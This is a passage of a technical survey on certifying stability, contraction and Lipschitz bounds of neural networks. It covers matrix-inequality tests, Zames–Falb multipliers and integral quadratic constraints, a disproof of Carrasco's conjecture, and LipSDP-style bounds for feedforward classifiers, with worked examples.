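| −1 to 1 | (−ρ²P + WᵀQW, 0), (0, P − Q) | (−2(1 − c)P + WᵀQW, P), (P, −Q) |
| 0 to 1 | (−ρ²P, WᵀQ), (QW, P − 2Q) | (−2(1 − c)P, P + WᵀQ), (P + QW, −2Q) |

The diagonal matrix Q plays the role of Λ. In each case, substituting C = W, B = I, and A = 0 for discrete time or A = −I for continuous time into the general test gives the matrix. A matrix W satisfies a Hopfield inequality exactly when Wᵀ satisfies the corresponding firing-rate inequality, so the Hopfield inequalities need no separate study.

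In the discrete-time entry for slopes from −1 to 1, the blocks separate into P ≤ Q and WᵀQW ≤ ρ²P. We can choose P = Q, so the test reduces to finding a positive diagonal Q for which WᵀQW − Q is negative definite. This condition, called Schur diagonal stability, means that W shortens every nonzero vector when each neuron is measured in a suitable unit. It therefore has the form of a small-gain test with the best choice of units.

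### What monotonicity adds

Many analyses of recurrent networks use only the bounds −1 and 1 on the slopes, although the slopes of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are never negative. Gokhale and colleagues prove that every W that passes a test for slopes from −1 to 1 also passes the corresponding test for slopes from 0 to 1. The converse fails, for example, in discrete time when W has the rows (0.8, −0.7) and (0.7, −0.8). With Q = I and a P with rows (0.8, −0.7) and (−0.7, 0.8), the inequality for slopes from 0 to 1 holds with ρ ≈ 0.89, so the network contracts for every activation function with slopes in that range. If slopes down to −1 were allowed, the first neuron could return its input unchanged while the second reversed the sign of its input. The network would then be unstable, because it would multiply its state by the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.7) and (−0.7, 0.8), which has the eigenvalue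 1.5.

The continuous-time test again accepts a larger set of matrices W. If W passes a discrete-time test with factor ρ, it passes the continuous-time test with rate c = (1 − ρ²)/2. For slopes from 0 to 1, this follows because subtracting the matrix with rows (P, −P) and (−P, P), which has no negative eigenvalue, from the discrete-time matrix gives the continuous-time matrix with 2(1 − c) = 1 + ρ². Intuitively, the state of x' = −x + F(x) always moves towards F(x), so if F brings any two points closer together, the motion does too.

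For a single neuron with activation slopes from 0 to 1, the continuous-time test accepts every weight below 1, while the discrete-time test accepts only weights between −1 and 1. With weight −10, for example, the continuous network x' = −x + tanh(−10x) contracts at rate 1, because the tanh term only strengthens the pull towards 0. The discrete network x⁺ = tanh(−10x) jumps back and forth between values near 1 and −1 forever. Simulating the continuous network in time steps of length 1 gives this discrete network, so a certificate for the continuous model does not carry over to a coarse simulation of it.

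For symmetric W, the continuous-time test with slopes from 0 to 1 succeeds exactly when the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1. The certified rate is 1 minus that eigenvalue, or 1 if no eigenvalue is positive. No weaker condition could guarantee stability, because the allowed activation functions include φ(v) = v, which makes the network linear. The 1994 condition that W have no positive eigenvalue is stricter because it covers activation functions of any steepness.

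For weights that are not symmetric, an exact test of contraction in some norm |x|_P has to check one inequality for each pattern of slopes 0 and 1, which makes 2ⁿ inequalities for n neurons. The single LMI takes only polynomial time to check but may reject a contracting network. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, call this LMI sharp, meaning that it is the tightest condition the S-procedure yields with these multipliers. They also give a formula with free parameters for all matrices W that satisfy it, which is useful for training.

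### One equilibrium or all trajectories

Contraction implies that the network has exactly one equilibrium for each constant input and that every trajectory approaches it exponentially. It also limits the effect of a varying input or a disturbance to the state. If two copies of a contracting network differ by a disturbance of size at most d, the distance between them eventually falls to about d/c or less, where c is the contraction rate. Proving stability at one equilibrium guarantees neither this convergence for every constant input nor the bound on disturbances.

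The difference appears in the Hopfield network

x₁' = −x₁ + 4 tanh(x₂) + u₁

x₂' = −x₂ − 4 tanh(x₁) + u₂.

For every constant input, the network has one equilibrium that attracts all states. A Lur'e–Postnikov function with no quadratic part proves this. Let x̃ and w̃ be the deviations of the states and activations from their equilibrium values, and let V be the sum of the integrals of the two shifted activation functions. The terms with the weights 4 and −4 cancel in the time derivative of V, which leaves −w̃₁x̃₁ − w̃₂x̃₂. This is negative away from the equilibrium.

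Yet the network does not contract in any norm |x|_P. Gokhale and colleagues prove this for the firing-rate network with the same weights, and the result carries over by transposing W. Contraction requires one diagonal entry of P to be more than four times the other where only one neuron responds to small changes, and the opposite where only the other neuron responds.

Because of this conflict, a varying input can make small errors grow. Suppose u holds the state near (0, 5) for one unit of time, then near (5, 0) for one unit, and keeps alternating. The neuron with the state near 5 is saturated and barely responds. A small difference between two copies of the network under this same input then grows about 1.9-fold every two units of time, even though the network settles under any constant input.

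Conversely, a proof about a single equilibrium can use tools that a proof about all pairs of trajectories cannot. These include the integral term in V, offset sectors around the equilibrium, constraints between neurons that share an activation function, and the copositive constraints for ReLU, which can replace 2wᵀΛ(v − w) in the basic test but do not hold for differences between trajectories.

The loop x⁺ = f(x), where f is the two-neuron network, shows why offset sectors are useful. Each step multiplies the deviation from the equilibrium by the first neuron's gain minus the second's. If each neuron's slope can be anything from 0 to 1, the gains can be 1 and 0, and the deviation then never changes. A test that uses only these slope bounds therefore cannot prove convergence. Within distance 1 of the equilibrium, the offset sectors bound the factor between −0.93 and −0.26, so every trajectory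 that starts there converges.

A network that stores several memories has several stable equilibria, so it cannot be contracting, and none of those equilibria can be proved globally stable. Avram (2026), in *Threshold Networks*, gives the exact threshold above which this can happen in networks where no neuron inhibits another. Let W have no negative entries, and let all neurons share one nonnegative, nondecreasing activation function φ with slope at most L. The network x' = −x + φ(βWx), with an overall strength β ≥ 0, has one globally attracting equilibrium for every such φ as long as βρ(W) < 1/L, where ρ(W) is the largest magnitude of an eigenvalue of W. This half of the result is classical. Above the threshold, Avram constructs, for any chosen number, a smooth and bounded φ in the class that gives the network at least that many stable equilibria. A stability proof above the threshold therefore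 has to use more about the activation function than monotonicity and a slope limit.

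## Constraints across time: Zames–Falb multipliers and integral quadratic constraints

The basic stability test examines one time step at a time, so its certificates also cover activation functions that change from step to step. A trained network applies the same function at every step, and ignoring this can make a test far too cautious. Take the transfer function

G(z) = (1.1z + 0.6) / (z² + 1.8z + 0.9)

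in a loop with one function φ that has φ(0) = 0 and slopes between 0 and κ. The linear part computes

v_{t+2} = −1.8v_{t+1} − 0.9v_t + 1.1w_{t+1} + 0.6w_t.

With a constant gain, w = kv, the loop is stable as long as both roots of z² + (1.8 − 1.1k)z + 0.9 − 0.6k lie inside the unit circle. For positive k, the loop stays stable until one root reaches z = 1 at k = 3.7/1.7 ≈ 2.18. The circle criterion requires Re G(e^{iθ}) < 1/κ at every frequency. Since the real part of G reaches about 4.55, the criterion proves stability only up to κ ≈ 0.22. Constraints that link signals at different times can narrow this tenfold gap.

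### The off-by-one constraint

For slopes from 0 to 1, let u = v − w. Recall that, among neurons that share an activation function, multiplying the lists of w and u in matching order gives at least as large a total as any other pairing. The values of a single neuron at times 0, 1, …, T also lie on one graph, so the same inequality applies to them. We add the pair (0, 0), which lies on the graph too, and match each w_t with the u of the previous step. The extra zeros go with w₀ and u_T, so

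w₀u₀ + w₁u₁ + … + w_T u_T ≥ w₁u₀ + w₂u₁ + … + w_T u_{T−1}.

With u₋₁ = 0, this is the off-by-one constraint:

Σ w_t(u_t − u_{t−1}) ≥ 0, summed from t = 0 to any T.

Individual terms of the sum can be negative. If a tanh neuron receives inputs 3 and then 1, its outputs are 0.995 and 0.762, and u is 2.005 and then 0.238. The second term is 0.762 · (0.238 − 2.005) ≈ −1.35, but the first is 1.99, so the total is positive. A neuron whose function changed between the two steps could output 0 and then 0.9 for the same inputs. Both outputs satisfy the sector bound, but the sum is 0.9 · (0.1 − 3) = −2.61, so the off-by-one constraint excludes them.

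Unlike the constraints between neurons, this one survives the removal of biases, because each shifted function φ̃ᵢ still stays the same over time.

### Zames–Falb multipliers

The same argument works for a shift by any number of steps, into the past or the future. Let h_j ≥ 0 be the weight of the constraint for shift j, where j is any non-zero integer, and let the weights add up to at most 1. Adding the weighted constraints, and using w_t u_t ≥ 0 for whatever weight remains, gives

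Σ w_t(u_t − Σ_j h_j u_{t−j}) ≥ 0

for signals of finite energy, meaning that the sum of their squares is finite. For slopes up to κ instead of 1, u becomes v − w/κ. The function M(z) = 1 − Σ_j h_j z^{−j} is a Zames–Falb multiplier, or O'Shea–Zames–Falb multiplier. The loop is stable for every φ with slopes from 0 to κ if some choice of weights makes

Re[M(e^{iθ})(G(e^{iθ}) − 1/κ)] < 0 at every θ.

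With M = 1 this is the circle criterion. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the real part of M is never negative, so multiplying by M turns each point of the curve G − 1/κ by at most 90 degrees. The test succeeds if some M turns the whole curve into the left half of the plane. If φ is odd, like tanh without a bias, (−u, −w) also lies on its graph, so the weights h_j may have either sign as long as their absolute values add up to at most 1.

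R. O'Shea proposed these multipliers in the 1960s. Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*, credit G. Zames and P. Falb with the rigorous treatment in continuous time, and J. Willems and R. Brockett with a discrete-time version that also allows the weights to vary with time. According to Kharitenko, earlier tests for slope-restricted functions are special cases of the criterion, which researchers in signal processing and optimization rediscovered several times. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (2018) explains that a finite multiplier with enough shifts can replace any infinite one, so a computer can search over finitely many shifts without losing much.

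### Integral quadratic constraints

In 1997 A. Megretski and A. Rantzer published a general framework for constraints on whole signals. Let v̂ and ŵ be the Fourier transforms of the signals v and w, and let Π(e^{iθ}) be a Hermitian matrix for each frequency. The signals satisfy the integral quadratic constraint (IQC) defined by Π if

∫ (v̂, ŵ)\* Π(e^{iθ}) (v̂, ŵ) dθ ≥ 0,

where the integral runs from 0 to 2π. A constant Π gives an ordinary quadratic constraint summed over time. For a Zames–Falb multiplier and slopes from 0 to 1, Π has the rows (0, M\*) and (M, −M − M\*).

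A Lyapunov proof moves forward in time, so it needs the constraint in a different form. We pass v and w through a stable linear filter, which starts at zero and remembers past values, and call its output r. The constraint is then a condition on the sum of r_tᵀSr_t, where S is a constant symmetric matrix. Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021), in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, distinguish two versions:

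- A soft IQC requires the sum over all time to be nonnegative.
- A hard IQC requires the sum from 0 to T to be nonnegative for every T.

The same frequency-domain constraint can be hard or soft, depending on how we write the sum. One example is the constraint that pairs each w with the u of the next step, where u is the neuron's input minus its output w. For signals of finite energy, the sums of w_t u_t − w_{t−1}u_t and of w_{t−1}u_{t−1} − w_{t−1}u_t over all time are equal, since they differ only by a delay in one term. Their running totals can still differ. If the tanh neuron receives 1, then 3, then 0 forever, the running total of the first sum is 0.18, then 0.65 from the second step on. The running total of the second sum is 0, then −1.35, then 0.65 from the third step on. The first sum defines a hard IQC, but the second defines only a soft one because its running total can be negative.

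A soft constraint is guaranteed to hold only when the signals have finite energy, which a stability proof has to establish. Megretski and Rantzer's theorem avoids this circularity by scaling the nonlinearity up gradually from zero. With a hard constraint, a direct Lyapunov argument is enough.

### The filter and the larger Lyapunov matrix

For shifts of up to ℓ steps, the filter stores the last ℓ values of v and w. With n neurons this adds 2ℓn states. The Lyapunov function becomes V = x̂ᵀPx̂, where x̂ contains the state x and everything the filter stores, so V can depend on the recent history of the loop as well as its present state. The test looks for P and weights in S such that, for some ε > 0,

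V(x̂_{t+1}) − V(x̂_t) + r_tᵀSr_t ≤ −ε|x̂_t|²

for all values of x̂ and w. This is again a linear matrix inequality. Adding it up from 0 to T cancels the intermediate values of V. The sum of the r terms is nonnegative because the constraint is hard, and V itself is never negative, so

ε Σ |x̂_t|² ≤ V(x̂₀).

The bound doesn't depend on T, so x̂ converges to zero. V may increase at steps where r_tᵀSr_t is negative, which the basic test would not allow.

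The drawback is that P becomes larger. A network with 64 neurons and ℓ = 1 adds 128 states, which adds more than 8,000 unknown entries to P.

### What networks gain

Pauli and colleagues measured the trade-off on a car-steering loop with 64 tanh neurons, which Yin and colleagues had analysed with the off-by-one constraint. Pauli's group computed an ellipsoid xᵀXx ≤ 1 of starting states from which the loop provably returns to its equilibrium. A smaller trace of X, the sum of its diagonal entries, indicates a larger ellipsoid.

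| Constraints on each neuron | Trace of X | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time step | 3.842 | 98 | 0.9 s |
| Also w with the previous u | 2.726 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| Also w with the next u | 2.696 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

Multipliers that match w only with earlier values of u are causal, and the others are acausal. In this example the causal terms reduced the trace by 29 percent. The acausal terms reduced it by only another 1 percent and took 17 times as long.

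Links across time sometimes help even less. In a second experiment, Pauli and colleagues analysed a pendulum controlled by ten tanh neurons without biases. Links between each neuron and its own past hardly enlarged the ellipsoid. Links between different neurons clearly enlarged it, but they would generally be invalid in a network with biases.

For ReLU, the constraints across time are stronger. The products of the nonnegative signals w and w − v, which gave constraints within one time step, are also nonnegative across different times. For instance, w_t(u_t − u_{t−1}) equals w_t(w_{t−1} − v_{t−1}), because w_t u_t = 0. Each term of the off-by-one sum is therefore nonnegative by itself, and the weights no longer have to add up to at most 1. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) developed such constraints for a single ReLU, and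 Vahedi Noori and colleagues extended them to many ReLUs in 2026. They bounded the gain of a loop with two ReLUs, meaning the largest ratio between the size of the output signal and that of the disturbance, each measured by the square root of its energy:

| Past steps ℓ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU constraints, with filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU constraints, grouped steps | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
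| Zames–Falb, with filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Zames–Falb, grouped steps | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The "grouped steps" rows use no filter. They treat ℓ + 1 consecutive steps as one large step and constrain the signals only within each group. With a filter, one past step cuts the Zames–Falb bound by a factor of eight, a larger reduction than grouping achieves with three past steps. Lengthening the filter can never make the optimal bound worse, because the test can give the extra signals zero weight. For the ReLU constraints with a filter, the computing time rose from 0.46 seconds at ℓ = 0 to 1.34 seconds at ℓ = 3, a modest increase, but the loop has only two neurons.

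Ebihara and colleagues combined the nonnegativity of ReLU with constraints between neurons at a single time step. They varied two weights of a recurrent network with six ReLUs and mapped the values for which each test proved stability. Adding copositive multipliers to Zames–Falb and polytopic ones enlarged the certified region. A cruder small-gain test that uses only the nonnegativity of the outputs certified a much smaller region. However, it succeeded at some points where the combined Zames–Falb and polytopic test failed, such as the weight changes (1.0, 1.4). Ebihara and colleagues expected their approach to extend to several time steps. Vahedi Noori and colleagues, whose constraints use only the signs of the individual products, also leave combining general copositive constraints with a filter to future work.

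### Carrasco's conjecture

J. Carrasco conjectured that if a discrete-time loop with one nonlinearity is stable, with a uniform bound on its gain, for every bounded nondecreasing φ, then some Zames–Falb multiplier proves that stability. The conjecture also covers slopes from 0 to κ, because a loop transformation replaces G by G − 1/κ and makes the upper slope limit infinite.

Su and colleagues analysed the conjecture in three steps. First, the time-varying constraints describe nondecreasing functions completely. They include the inequality (w_k − w_l)(u_k − u_l) ≥ 0 for any two times k and l. Two signals that satisfy all of these inequalities have the same ordering, so a nondecreasing function can reproduce them to any accuracy. Second, if a time-varying multiplier proves stability for a time-invariant linear part, then so does an ordinary Zames–Falb multiplier. The remaining step is to show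 that a loop with no multiplier must be unstable for some φ. This requires a lossless S-procedure, but the known versions handle only finitely many constraints, and a signal of unlimited length needs infinitely many.

Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, proved a weaker statement about d copies of G with a single nonlinearity acting jointly on all their outputs. This nonlinearity is the gradient of a convex function of d variables, which generalizes a nondecreasing function of one variable. Running the test on the copies gives the same answer as running it on G alone. Whenever the test fails, some number of copies and some joint nonlinearity make the loop's gain exceed any chosen bound. The test is therefore exact for the whole family of copied loops, but a single loop might still be stable when its copies are not. Kharitenko and Scherer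 suspected that this happens because the standard upper bound on the structured singular value μ is similarly exact for an enlarged problem with copies of the matrix but not for the original one.

Their numerical example was the transfer function from the start of this section. For this loop, two frequencies, 72 and 144 degrees, are enough to rule out Zames–Falb multipliers above κ ≈ 1.841. Every M is a sum, with nonnegative weights, of the constant 1 and the functions 1 − z^{−j}. At these frequencies z⁵ = 1, so only j = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give different non-zero functions. Taking M to be each of these four functions and the constant 1 in turn, we multiply Re[M(G − 1/κ)] at 72 degrees by 5.76 and add its value at 144 degrees. From κ = 1.841 upwards, all five totals are nonnegative. The total is therefore nonnegative for every M, so Re[M(G − 1/κ)] cannot be negative at both frequencies. Kharitenko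 and Scherer printed the limit as 1.86, but Kharitenko's later value of 1.8408 agrees with this calculation.

### The disproof

In July 2026 Kharitenko proved that the loop is stable for some κ above this limit, which disproves the conjecture. Zames–Falb constraints contain only products of a w and a u. Other quadratic constraints could also include squares such as u₁² or products such as u₁u₂, and it was unclear whether these add anything beyond expressions that are nonnegative for all numbers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied an example with two time steps that settled the question:

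u₁² + u₂² + w₁² + w₂² + 1.5u₁w₁ + 2u₂w₁ − 4u₁w₂ + 1.5u₂w₂ ≥ 0.

This holds whenever w₁ and w₂ are the values of one nondecreasing function at u₁ and u₂, with φ(0) = 0. Suppose, for example, that 0 ≤ u₂ ≤ u₁. Then u = (a + b, a) and w = (c + d, c) for some nonnegative a, b, c and d. The four mixed terms add up to

2c(0.5a − 1.25b) + 2d(1.75a + 0.75b) ≥ −2.5bc.

Since |u| ≥ b, |w| ≥ √2·c, and 1.25 < √2, the mixed terms are at least −2|u||w|. The expression is therefore at least (|u| − |w|)², which is nonnegative. Similar calculations cover the other orderings.

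This inequality cannot be written as a Zames–Falb constraint plus an expression that is always nonnegative. Its mixed terms are 2wᵀBu, where B has the rows (0.75, 1) and (−2, 0.75). Subtracting a Zames–Falb constraint with a doubly hyperdominant matrix Q replaces B by B − Q. The remaining expression is nonnegative for all u and w only if B − Q does not lengthen any vector, so each column of B − Q must have length at most 1. The upper right entry of Q cannot be positive, so that entry of B − Q is at least 1. It must then be exactly 1, and the entry below it must be 0, which makes the lower right entry of Q equal to 0.75. The second row of Q cannot have a negative sum, so its lower left entry is at least −0.75. The lower left entry of B − Q is then at most −1.25, so the first column of B − Q is longer than 1.

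Kharitenko described every quadratic constraint that nondecreasing functions satisfy over a window of N steps. The N values of u, together with 0, can occur in (N + 1)! orders. Zero is included because φ(0) = 0 fixes a point on the graph. In each order, w has the same ordering as u, so the gaps between neighbouring values, N for u and N for w, are all nonnegative. The quadratic expression can be written in terms of these 2N gaps, and its matrix must then be copositive. This gives 6 conditions for N = 2, 120 for N = 4 and 5,040 for N = 6, but half are redundant because reversing all signs doesn't change a quadratic expression. Each constraint holds for every window along the signal, so a filter that stores the N − 1 past steps turns it into a hard IQC.

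Kharitenko replaced each copositivity condition by the usual stricter one that a semidefinite program can handle. The largest slopes κ for which each test proved the example loop stable were:

| Steps in the window N | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zames–Falb constraints | 0.2845 | 0.8035 | 1.7046 | 1.7336 | 1.8315 |
| All quadratic constraints | 0.3317 | 1.2304 | 2.0784 | 2.1466 | 2.1466 |

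For N ≥ 4, the new test proves stability for values of κ above 1.8408, the limit for Zames–Falb multipliers of any length. Solver rounding errors cannot explain the difference, since Kharitenko also gives matrices with exact rational entries that prove stability for κ = 2.

The new limit of 2.1466 is almost the true one. At κ = 73/34 ≈ 2.1471, the loop can oscillate forever. Let φ be zero up to v = 0.2673 and then rise with slope 2.1471, which is a ReLU with a bias and a gain. Then v can repeat the values

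0.7331, 0.2673, −0.5409,

for which w is 1, 0, 0. Substituting these numbers into the equation for v_{t+2} confirms that the cycle continues. The equilibrium at zero is stable, since φ is zero around it, so the oscillation is a hidden one. Constant gains remain stable up to 2.18, so this loop is also a counterexample to Kalman's conjecture, and a narrow one, since the slopes that stay below 2.18 yet allow the cycle begin only at 2.1471.

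Zames–Falb multipliers thus fail to certify about 14 percent of the range of stable slopes here. The disproof does not yet offer a practical replacement for them in network analysis. The new test covers one nonlinearity, and its number of conditions grows factorially with the window, even without constraints between neurons. Kharitenko suggests looking for constraints that are easier to compute. Another option is to let the partial sums of a hard IQC fall below zero by an amount that depends on the filter's state, which could make the test more powerful.

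### Learning the constraint during training

In the tests so far, the network is given and a solver then looks for the best multiplier weights. If the network has not yet been trained, a designer can choose an IQC in advance and build the network so that it always satisfies that constraint. An IQC that lets the network react more strongly to its input leaves less room for fast contraction of the whole system. In *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design*, Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) learn the IQC during training.

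The application is an observer, an algorithm that estimates the state of a machine from its measurements. A neural network in the observer learns the part of the machine's behaviour that the model leaves out. Before training, a solver computes a set of certificates for different contraction rates, each with its own Lyapunov matrix, constraint and observer gain. For a fixed contraction rate, the matrix inequality is linear in the unknowns if the product of the Lyapunov matrix and the observer gain is treated as one unknown. Any weighted average of the certificates is therefore also a valid certificate, for a rate at least as fast as the slowest in the set. Training adjusts the weights of the average and the network's parameters by gradient descent, without solving any semidefinite programs.

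In experiments with a linear model plus an unknown nonlinear term, the learned constraints gave more accurate approximations than fixed ones. The contraction guarantee holds for every value of the weights, so it holds even if poor training reduces accuracy. However, these learned IQCs are static, meaning that they compare two inputs at the same time step and use no filter.

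## Lipschitz bounds for feedforward networks

The Lipschitz constant L of a feedforward network, such as an image classifier, is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. The network has no state that could converge or diverge, but the incremental constraints that prove contraction in systems with state also give upper bounds on L. The standard method for computing such bounds is LipSDP with diagonal multipliers.

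### The certified radius

In 2013 C. Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier misclassify an image. Researchers call the altered images adversarial. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L limits how small these changes can be.

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose that at some input the chosen class i leads every other class by at least m, the margin. Class j can win only if the difference fⱼ − fᵢ rises by m. This difference is the product of the output vector with a vector that has 1 in position j, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and whose length is √2. If the input moves by a distance r, the output moves by at most Lr, so the difference changes by at most √2·Lr. The classifier therefore keeps its choice as long as

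r < m / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which Fazlyab and colleagues used to turn LipSDP bounds into robustness guarantees. With L = 18.79, a bound for one of the small digit classifiers discussed below, a margin of 10 gives a radius of 0.376. In a 28 by 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1. A change of length 0.376 spread evenly over all 784 pixels alters each by 0.013, or about 3 steps on the usual 0 to 255 grey scale.

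Only the ratio of margin to L matters, because doubling all the scores doubles both. A smaller L therefore makes a classifier more robust only if the margins shrink by a smaller factor. We can avoid the factor √2 by bounding the Lipschitz constant of fⱼ − fᵢ directly, with the last weight matrix replaced by the difference of its rows j and i. This takes a separate bound for each pair of classes, or 45 bounds for ten digits.

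### Exact constants and layer products

For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, a ReLU network is a linear function. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of this function's matrix over all patterns that occur, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns. A. Virmaux and K. Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

Szegedy and colleagues used an upper bound that takes much less computation. An activation function with slopes between −1 and 1 never moves two signals further apart, so L is at most the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values ‖W‖. This bound is often loose, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. It also does not use the fact that ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease.

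### Deriving LipSDP

Take a network with one hidden layer, with weights W¹ into the layer and W² out of it, and compare two inputs that differ by Δx. The neuron inputs differ by Δv = W¹Δx, the neuron outputs by some Δw, and the network outputs by Δf = W²Δw. For slopes from 0 to 1, the incremental constraint with a diagonal matrix T of nonnegative weights proves that |Δf|² ≤ ρ|Δx|² if

|W²Δw|² − ρ|Δx|² + 2ΔwᵀT(W¹Δx − Δw) ≤ 0

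for all Δx and Δw. In other words, the following matrix must have no positive eigenvalue:

| | Δx | Δw |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | −ρI | W¹ᵀT |
| Δw | TW¹ | W²ᵀW² − 2T |

Deeper networks need no new idea, only the stacked form B**x** = φ(A**x** + b), which gives Δv = AΔ**x** and Δw = BΔ**x** for two inputs. Let C be the matrix that takes **x** to the output, apart from the last bias, and let E be the matrix that picks the input out of **x**. The condition becomes

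CᵀC − ρEᵀE + AᵀTB + BᵀTA − 2BᵀTB ≤ 0,

where "≤ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Since ρ and T enter linearly, a semidefinite program can find the smallest ρ, and √ρ is then an upper bound on L.

The condition depends on φ only through its slope range and does not involve the biases. The bound therefore holds for all biases and all activation functions with slopes from 0 to 1, which limits how tight it can be for a particular network.

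### A bound by hand

The two-neuron network f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5 is small enough to solve completely. Its weights are W¹ = (−1, −1), written as a column, and W² = (−1, 1), written as a row. Both have length √2, so the layer product gives the bound 2. For LipSDP, let t₁ and t₂ be the diagonal entries of T. The matrix is

| | Δx | Δw₁ | Δw₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δx | −ρ | −t₁ | −t₂ |
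| Δw₁ | −t₁ | 1 − 2t₁ | −1 |
| Δw₂ | −t₂ | −1 | 1 − 2t₂ |

For the vector (1, −1, 0), the quadratic form equals −ρ + 2t₁ + 1 − 2t₁ = 1 − ρ for any choice of weights, so ρ cannot be less than 1. Since t₁ = t₂ = 1 already proves ρ = 1, the LipSDP bound is exactly 1.

Only the weights t₁ = t₂ = 1 achieve ρ = 1. For this ρ, the quadratic form is zero at the vector (1, −1, 0). A negative semidefinite matrix sends every vector where its quadratic form is zero to the zero vector. Here the matrix sends (1, −1, 0) to (t₁ − 1, t₁ − 1, 1 − t₂), so t₁ = t₂ = 1.

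The slope of f at any point is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. If each slope could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the difference could reach 2, which is the layer product. Slopes between 0 and 1 allow a difference of at most 1, which is the LipSDP bound. But the inputs of the two neurons always differ by 2, so when one neuron has slope 1 the other has slope 0.07, and the true constant is about 0.93. Biases of −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1 would raise the true constant above 0.999, so no bound that ignores the biases could be lower than 1.

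### The experiments of 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per neuron, LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer, and LipSDP-Network, which Pauli and colleagues disproved, adds weights for pairs of neurons. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still repeats the error, stating the program with the 2019 set of multipliers.

The experiments ran on a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000. Six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long, which is close to cubic growth. LipSDP-Layer took 3 and 473 seconds for the same two sizes.

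For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of five layers, bounded each block separately and multiplied the results. This let them bound a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each (50,000 neurons in total) in about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Splitting the network makes the bound looser, because multiplying block bounds has the same weakness as multiplying layer norms. It also doesn't help with wide layers, as *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) points out.

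On classifiers with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that the true constants were very close to a simple lower bound, the largest singular value of the product of all the weight matrices. That product is the whole network if φ(v) = v, and LipSDP also covers this φ, so its bound cannot fall below that singular value.

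For a particular ReLU network, however, the value need not be a lower bound. With φ as ReLU, the network φ(x) − φ(−x) equals x and has Lipschitz constant 1, but its weights (1, −1) and (1, −1) multiply to 2. A LipSDP bound close to the simple lower bound is nearly the best possible for a method that covers all activation functions with slopes from 0 to 1, but it may still be well above the Lipschitz constant of the particular network.

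### Working layer by layer

In a feedforward network, each layer receives signals only from the layer before it, so most blocks of the LipSDP matrix are zero. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used this sparsity to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This loses no accuracy, and its computational advantage over plain LipSDP grows with depth.

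We can also pass through the network one layer at a time. The incremental constraint for the first layer, with weights T₁, implies

|Δx|² ≥ |Δx|² − 2(Δw¹)ᵀT₁(W¹Δx − Δw¹).

For a given Δw¹, the right side is smallest at Δx = W¹ᵀT₁Δw¹, which gives

|Δx|² ≥ (Δw¹)ᵀM₁Δw¹,  M₁ = 2T₁ − T₁W¹W¹ᵀT₁.

So a given change in the first layer's outputs requires an input change of at least a certain size. If M₁ is positive definite, the same step works for the next layer, with

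M₂ = 2T₂ − T₂W²M₁⁻¹W²ᵀT₂,

and so on through all the hidden layers. At the end, if W is the output weight matrix and M the last matrix in the chain, |Δf|² is at most |Δx|² times the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. The computation never has to hold more than a few matrices at once. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that its memory use therefore does not grow with depth.

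Any weights that keep all the Ms positive definite give a valid bound, but the best T₁ depends on later layers. As a compromise, ECLipsE (Y. Xu and S. Sivaranjani, 2024) chooses each layer's weights with a small semidefinite program that accounts only for the next layer. Its faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no semidefinite program. It gives all neurons in a layer the same weight, 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the weight matrix into the layer and M is the matrix from the previous layer (the identity for the first layer).

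In the two-neuron network this eigenvalue is 2, so T₁ = ½I. M₁ has the rows (¾, −¼) and (−¼, ¾), and the bound is √2 ≈ 1.41, the geometric mean of LipSDP's 1 and the layer product's 2. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) multiply the weight by a number c between 0 and 2. The bound for the two-neuron network then becomes √(2/c), which approaches 1 as c approaches 2.

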